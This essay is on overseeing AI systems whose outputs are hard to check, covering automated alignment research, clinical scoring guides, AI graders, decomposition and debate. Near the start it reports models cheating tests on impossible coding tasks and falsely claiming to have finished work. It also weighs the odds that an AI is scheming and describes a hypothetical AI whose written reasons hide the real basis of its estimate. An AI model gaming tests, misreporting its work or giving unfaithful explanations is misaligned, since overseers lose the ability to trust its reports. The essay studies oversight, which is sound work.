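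Papers that could all share a flaw justify less confidence than independent papers would. Suppose developers start by thinking there is a 50% chance that a new AI is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the AI is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the papers provide no evidence either way if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5%, which is roughly 50 times higher even though every paper reported its results accurately.

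Bowkis and colleagues are also skeptical about relying on easier tasks. Suppose developers want an AI that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those results are known. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI will learn to predict a flawed measure. Developers can't check how well its skill carries over to designing experiments unless they can already judge those experiments.

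The claim that AI's errors will be harder to find than people's has the least direct support. Bowkis and colleagues note that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. But the developers caught both models misrepresenting their work. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as AIs take on work that is harder to check.

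### The case for optimism

Leike thinks developers can avoid much of this problem by building an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have good reason to trust, instead of aligning a superintelligence themselves. They would still be able to understand its work, and much of that work has a measurable goal. For example, when a strong model learns from a weak teacher, researchers can measure how much of the gap between the teacher's performance and its own full ability the model closes.

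If an AI has poor judgment about which ideas are promising, Leike suggests letting it try many, filtering the findings, and having AIs replicate the most interesting ones several times. Like averaging, this should reduce noise but not shared errors. Leike also concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending much of the year on them.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith expects the difficulty of evaluation to vary with the type of research. Some research aims to improve a number. Other work resembles ordinary science, where researchers can check a hypothesis against experiments, and people have a good record of judging that. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, because people can assess it mainly by thinking about it, as in philosophy. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to study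 how AI's skills carry over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

Such studies could give supervisors a track record of how often extrapolation works. Researchers could hide the answers to hard questions in many fields, train models on the easy ones, and see in which fields the skill carried over. If it nearly always did, a supervisor would have some reason to expect the same in a field where no one knows the answers. The experiments by Canavan and colleagues are a small start, and the record so far isn't good. Even a much better record would come only from fields where someone knew the answers.

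*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK institute's alignment team, argues that research on making AI more capable has the advantage that its results can be tested safely. A company can let an AI trade with pretend money, then with real money, and learn from the results at an acceptable cost. There may be no comparably safe way to find out whether a superintelligence is aligned. According to the note, the disagreement may depend on how much we can learn about much more capable models from experiments on current ones, and on whether AI improves in small steps or large jumps.

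A commenter on the note is encouraged that progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between models as companies release them more often. Smaller gaps make each new model more like the last one people tested. But under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each model helps to assess its successor, so a mistake can carry forward. If each assessment independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%.

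## Checking the reasoning instead of the result

A supervisor who has no known answers to test against can still examine how someone reached a judgment. Nobody can say today whether a psychiatrist's five-year prognosis is right, but a colleague can see whether she read the whole file and asked about past episodes, or overlooked something obvious. This helps only if judgments made with more care or better methods tend to be more accurate. Hiring provides good evidence that they do, because employers eventually see how the people they hired perform.

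### Structured interviews

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. In a structured one, the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions, usually about the job, and scores each answer on a scale that the employer chose in advance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare the standard 1998 estimates of how well each kind predicts job performance with their own estimates from 2022:

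| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Average validity, 1998 estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Average validity, 2022 estimate | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation between settings, 2022 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Validity that about 90% of settings exceed, 2022 | 0.18 | −0.01 |

Suppose half the applicants would do well and the firm hires the half with the highest interview ratings. If the ratings have a validity of 0.42, about 64% of the people it hires will do well. If the validity is 0.19, about 56% will, compared with 50% if the firm picked at random.

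The 1998 figures were higher largely because of a statistical correction. If a firm hires only people who interview well, its employees' interview scores vary less than its applicants' scores did, which lowers the correlation between scores and job performance. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upward. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already worked at the firm, and firms had almost never used the interview being tested to hire them. Their scores varied nearly as much as applicants' would, so the large adjustment overstated how well interviews predict performance.

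Several features of structured interviews could explain their advantage. Asking everyone the same questions and fixing the scale in advance should reduce noise, but that is probably not the whole explanation. If structure only reduced noise, raising validity from 0.19 to 0.42 would require reliability to rise almost fivefold. Because reliability cannot exceed 1, two interviewers' ratings of the same applicants in unstructured interviews could then correlate at about 0.2 at most.

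The content of the questions probably matters too. Sackett and colleagues found that the best predictors were mostly specific to the job, such as structured interviews and tests of job knowledge (0.40), while general traits such as conscientiousness (0.21) did worse. Scoring answers one at a time may help by keeping a strong first impression from affecting the rest of the evaluation. Adding the scores by a fixed rule may also help, as it did for the social work readers whose separate ratings predicted clients' progress even though their overall predictions did not.

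These figures came from comparing interviews with later performance. A supervisor who uses a structured procedure for psychiatric prognosis assumes that structure helps there too.

### Scoring guides written by clinicians

Developers of medical AI use a similar design. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic medical conversations that it built with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion in HealthBench's scoring guides is worth a positive or negative number of points, and a grader marks it as met or not met.

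A guide in this style for assessing a patient's risk of violence might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States whether the patient has been violent before, citing the record | +8 |
| Considers whether the patient has access to weapons | +6 |
| Says what period the risk estimate covers | +4 |
| Treats strong family support as lowering the risk | +3 |
| Gives a diagnosis that the file doesn't support | −7 |

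An assessment that meets every positive criterion except the one about weapons earns 15 of 21 points, or 71%. If it also gives an unsupported diagnosis, its score falls to 38%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 met doctors' standards better than doctors did on HealthBench Professional, a newer set of tasks, even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access. This is stronger evidence that doctors approve of the model's answers than that patients who follow those answers would fare better.

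Clinicians often disagree about whether an AI's reply is acceptable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental health situations. They found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. If every reply has a correct verdict, at least one of any two clinicians who disagree is wrong, so even at 77% agreement clinicians must misjudge at least 11.5% of replies on average.

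OpenAI also reports that its automated tests scored the updated model at 91% compliance with the desired behavior in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI used its written guides to this behavior both to teach the model and to measure it, so the gain shows that the model learned the guides but not how good the guides are.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* examines why clinicians disagree. After a 90-minute training session, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies on eight five-point scales. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the scale. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that might encourage suicide than about replies to people with ADHD.

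The psychiatrists agreed least on the scale for how clear the AI was about its own limits. One gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5, because few of them reminded the user that they came from an AI. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. If the scale were split into yes-or-no items, such as "says that it is an AI", the psychiatrists would probably agree on nearly all of them. They would still disagree about how many points the reminder should earn, which is partly a question of values.

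### Turning experts' standards into an AI grader

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how to build a grader that applies experts' standards automatically:

1. Senior experts look at particular AI answers and explain in interviews what is good or bad about them.
2. A small team turns the reasons that keep coming up into written standards.
3. Other experts apply the standards independently. If they disagree too often, the team rewrites the unclear parts.
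4. Engineers adjust an AI grader until it reproduces the experts' labels about as well as it can.
5. The team tests the grader on answers that it didn't use for the adjustments.

They tried this on news reporting. The grader agreed with the experts on which sources were poor, with a kappa of 0.79. Two graders that AI coding agents built without the experts' standards scored 0.30 and 0.03. But the agents had to invent their own definition of a good source, so the low scores don't prove that their graders were worse at spotting unreliable reporting. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth, and that another panel might have set different standards.

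A model may need very few examples to learn to grade medical AI as physicians do. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, trained a fairly small model with 2 to 46 cases for each of five tasks. Its agreement with physicians rose on every task, and on three it matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement with each other.

Larger models that had only the published guides were less dependable. The table shows the average scores they gave to the same answers on two of the tasks:

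| Grader | Published diagnostic cases | "Landmark" diagnostic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 57% |

A hospital could therefore make the same medical AI look better or worse by changing the grader.

### How closely AI graders match clinicians

A high agreement rate can make a grader look better than it is. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five AI graders on 6,853 items that physicians had already marked. The physicians had marked 77% of the items as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time without catching any faults. The study therefore also measured agreement separately on the items marked as not met.

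Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared five AI graders with six clinicians on answers to questions from Rwandan health workers. The best grader, a Claude model, matched the clinicians on 4 of 11 criteria. Combining several graders raised this to only 5. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.53 among the AI graders, 0.32 among the clinicians, and 0.22 between the AI graders and the clinicians.

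None of the AI graders detected any demographic bias in about 3,000 answers, though local clinicians did. But the clinicians tended to favor answers written by other clinicians. Most of the AI graders favored long answers more than the clinicians did.

These results are much worse than HealthBench's, whose developers reported that an AI grader matched doctors on all 34 criteria they assessed. The scoring guides may explain part of the difference. HealthBench graders check whether an answer meets specific criteria for a specific case, while the clinicians in the Rwandan study scored general qualities from 1 to 5. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports a similar pattern across studies. Agreement between AI graders and clinicians was 0.82–0.93 for structured tasks such as extracting facts from records, and 0.47–0.71 for complex reasoning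 about diagnosis and safety, where physicians also disagree.

AI can write the guides too. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) used guides written by clinicians and guides written by AI to rank the same outputs. In the first four experiments, the clinicians' rankings agreed with each other more than with the AI rankings. In the last three, the AI rankings agreed with the clinicians' rankings at least as well as those agreed with each other. Agreement between AI and clinicians had improved slightly, but much of the reversal came from the clinicians agreeing less with each other.

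### What a good write-up can hide

High marks for reasoning don't guarantee that an AI used the evidence. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening of each case, up to about 40 words. On published cases, which typically ran to more than 1,000 words, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in a list of ten 42% of the time and ranked it first 12% of the time. On four of five questions about how to manage a patient, it earned at least 80% of the points. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the scoring guides reward good guesses and that some questions gave away important details.

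A supervisor can test a scoring guide for an AI's risk assessments without knowing any outcomes, by removing most of each patient's file and having the AI assess the risk again. If the new assessments score nearly as well, the guide isn't measuring how well the AI uses the file.

An experiment at two clinics in Nigeria exposed a more serious weakness. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers examined patients, wrote care plans, and revised the plans after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated each patient independently, and later evaluated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians also reviewed some of the cases, but only from the written notes.

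The academic reviewers preferred the plans revised with AI, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. Laboratory tests for malaria, anemia and urinary tract infection also showed no significant rise in the number of cases the plans would have detected.

A likely reason is that a reviewer can't see a symptom that the health worker missed or didn't write down. AI feedback can make a plan more complete and consistent with the notes even when the notes are wrong. An AI grader that reads only the notes has the same limitation, however closely it matches expert reviewers. The health workers didn't filter out the bad advice either. They followed about a third of the recommendations and did only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

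### Breaking a risk assessment into steps

*Decomposition* means splitting a question whose answer nobody can check into smaller questions, some of whose answers people can check. Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research group Ought, uses the example of deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. Someone without medical training can't tell which of two plausible answers is better, but can read a clinical trial and see which answer summarizes it correctly.

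Suppose an AI puts a psychiatric patient's risk of becoming violent in the next six months at 80%. The supervisor asks for the steps and looks for a way to check each one:

| Question | AI's answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| How often do similar patients become violent? | About a third of the time | Read the study the AI cites |
| Has he been violent before? | Yes, in a stabbing | Read the police report |
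| Has he threatened anyone recently? | Yes, his brother | Read the admission notes |
| Is he drinking heavily? | Yes | Check blood tests and ask his family |
| How much does each warning sign matter? | Each doubles the odds | Look for follow-up studies |
| What is the overall risk? | 80% | Redo the arithmetic |

One third is odds of 1 to 2. Doubling the odds three times gives 4 to 1, which is 80%, so the arithmetic is right. But according to the police report, the patient was the one who was stabbed. Without that warning sign, the odds are 2 to 1 and the risk is 67%. The supervisor has found a large error without waiting six months.

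The admission notes also say that he threatened his brother only when drunk. If the threats and the drinking together should double the odds only once, the risk falls to 50%. Whether they should is harder to settle, because correlated evidence is difficult to combine and perhaps no study has measured these two signs together.

Stuhlmüller's group tested decomposition on reading comprehension. A person had to choose between two answers to a question about an article they hadn't read, by asking smaller questions. The article was about a wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. A quotation from it could settle each dispute. In the psychiatric example, quotations can settle what happened to the patient but not what he will do.

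### Setting two AIs against each other

The supervisor in that example had to know that the police report was worth reading. In a *debate*, an opposing AI has a reason to point it out. For the same patient, a debate could go like this:

1. One AI argues that the patient is likely to become violent, and another argues that he isn't. Both have the full file, and each earns a reward for convincing the judge.
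2. The first cites the stabbing.
3. The second quotes the line in the police report that names the patient as the victim. The judge checks that one line.
4. The first gives up the stabbing and relies on the threats. The second replies that he made them only when drunk, so they shouldn't count separately from his drinking.
5. The judge decides which case is stronger.

Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people usually get AI advice this way. It cites experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate than they were with a debate. The consultant caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

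*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured what judges believed beforehand, so that existing knowledge wouldn't count as a benefit of debate. Debate helped human judges but not weaker AI judges. Consultancy didn't help, and accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about weak judges. Its judges saw a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and this difference in setup may explain why the findings conflict. The paper also cites tests of four kinds of oversight. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the supervised AI grew stronger.

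Researchers could measure accuracy in these experiments because they knew the answers. In the psychiatric debate, the two AIs might soon agree on every fact in the file and differ only on how much a drunken threat matters. If no study has measured that, the judge can rely on little except what psychiatrists generally believe.

### Guides that contain shared errors

The main objection to scoring guides is that they reward the errors experts share. Suppose that family support doesn't lower the risk for some patients, perhaps because they are most likely to attack their relatives. Under the example guide, an AI that recognizes this and meets every other positive criterion will score 86%, while one that repeats the experts' mistake can score 100%.

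One reply is that a written mistake is easier to find and correct. A model trained on thousands of decisions may contain the same belief about family support without anyone knowing. In the guide, that belief is a single line that an outside researcher can question, check against follow-up studies and delete. A supervisor could ask for evidence for each criterion and give fewer points to those that rest only on professional opinion.

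Checking the reasoning works best when someone has studied the criterion, even if nobody will learn the outcome of the current case. It doesn't help when experts haven't thought to include an important sign in their guide. Debate may help a little more, because an AI rewarded for winning has a reason to find research that contradicts the guide, but the judge still has to be willing to believe that research.

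### Experts who can't explain their judgments

A guide may also fail to capture what experts know, because people often explain their own judgments poorly. The three psychiatrists rated the severity and likelihood of possible harm separately, but the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.91. They seem to have formed one overall impression of risk and used it for both ratings.

Experts explain their reasoning better when asked about particular cases than when asked for general principles. The neonatal nurses who could sense an infection couldn't explain how until interviewers took them through specific incidents. Goldfarb and colleagues adapted their interviews from the same line of research. They show experts an actual AI answer and ask what would have changed their verdict on it.

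A supervisor can also compare how experts say they weigh different factors with how they actually weigh them. Suppose psychiatrists say they give equal weight to threats, drinking and past violence. A weighted sum fitted to their ratings might show that past violence counts four times as much as either of the others. This comparison doesn't require knowing the outcomes, but it can't show whether the stated weights or the actual ones are better.

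A guide can be useful without describing how experts think. Structured interviews, for example, replace the methods of interviewers who trust their instincts with a procedure that predicts performance better and doesn't depend on the interviewer's confidence, which is often misplaced.

### Explanations that didn't produce the answer

The reasoning a language model writes out may not describe how it reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it does. Suppose an AI has learned from its training data to rate patients from one neighborhood as more dangerous. It could give a patient from there a risk of 60% and cite his threats and his drinking as the reasons, without mentioning the neighborhood. Both facts are true, and a grader would give the explanation full marks. Approval training could make the problem worse by rewarding explanations that sound convincing.

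The supervisor can test for this by changing the address in the file. If the estimate falls to 40% and the explanation never mentioned the neighborhood, the explanation left out something that affected the estimate. The supervisor can also remove the threats from the file. If the estimate stays at 60%, the threats probably mattered less than the AI claimed, although the AI may have reached the same estimate from the drinking alone. These tests find only the influences that someone thinks to check.

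In some fields, an explanation can justify an answer even if it doesn't describe how the AI reached it. If every step of a mathematical proof is valid, the theorem is true, even if the AI guessed it first and found the proof afterward. The reasoning in a risk assessment gives weaker support because it depends on which facts the AI mentions. If a file contains ten worrying facts and ten reassuring ones, the AI could argue for either conclusion using only true statements. A debate makes it harder to mislead by omission because the opponent can bring up facts the first AI left out.

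Developers can also make the final answer depend on the written steps. The AI answers the smaller questions separately, and ordinary code combines the answers by a published rule. Goldfarb and colleagues use code this way for steps that require no judgment, such as adding up scores. In the psychiatric example, the neighborhood could then not affect the final calculation directly. It could still affect the AI's answer to a vague question, such as whether the patient seems hostile, so questions the record can answer are safer.

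Checking single steps against known facts is useful even if the explanation doesn't reflect how the AI reached its answer. If an assessment rests on five factual claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59%. Checking three of them and correcting any errors raises it to 81%. Checking claims in many assessments also shows how often the AI misreads records, and this takes days instead of years.

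An AI that reads police reports accurately may still misjudge how much a threat matters. When a forensic psychiatrist decides what a defendant believed at the moment of a killing, records and witnesses can help establish what he said and did. Inferring his belief from that evidence still depends on expert opinion.
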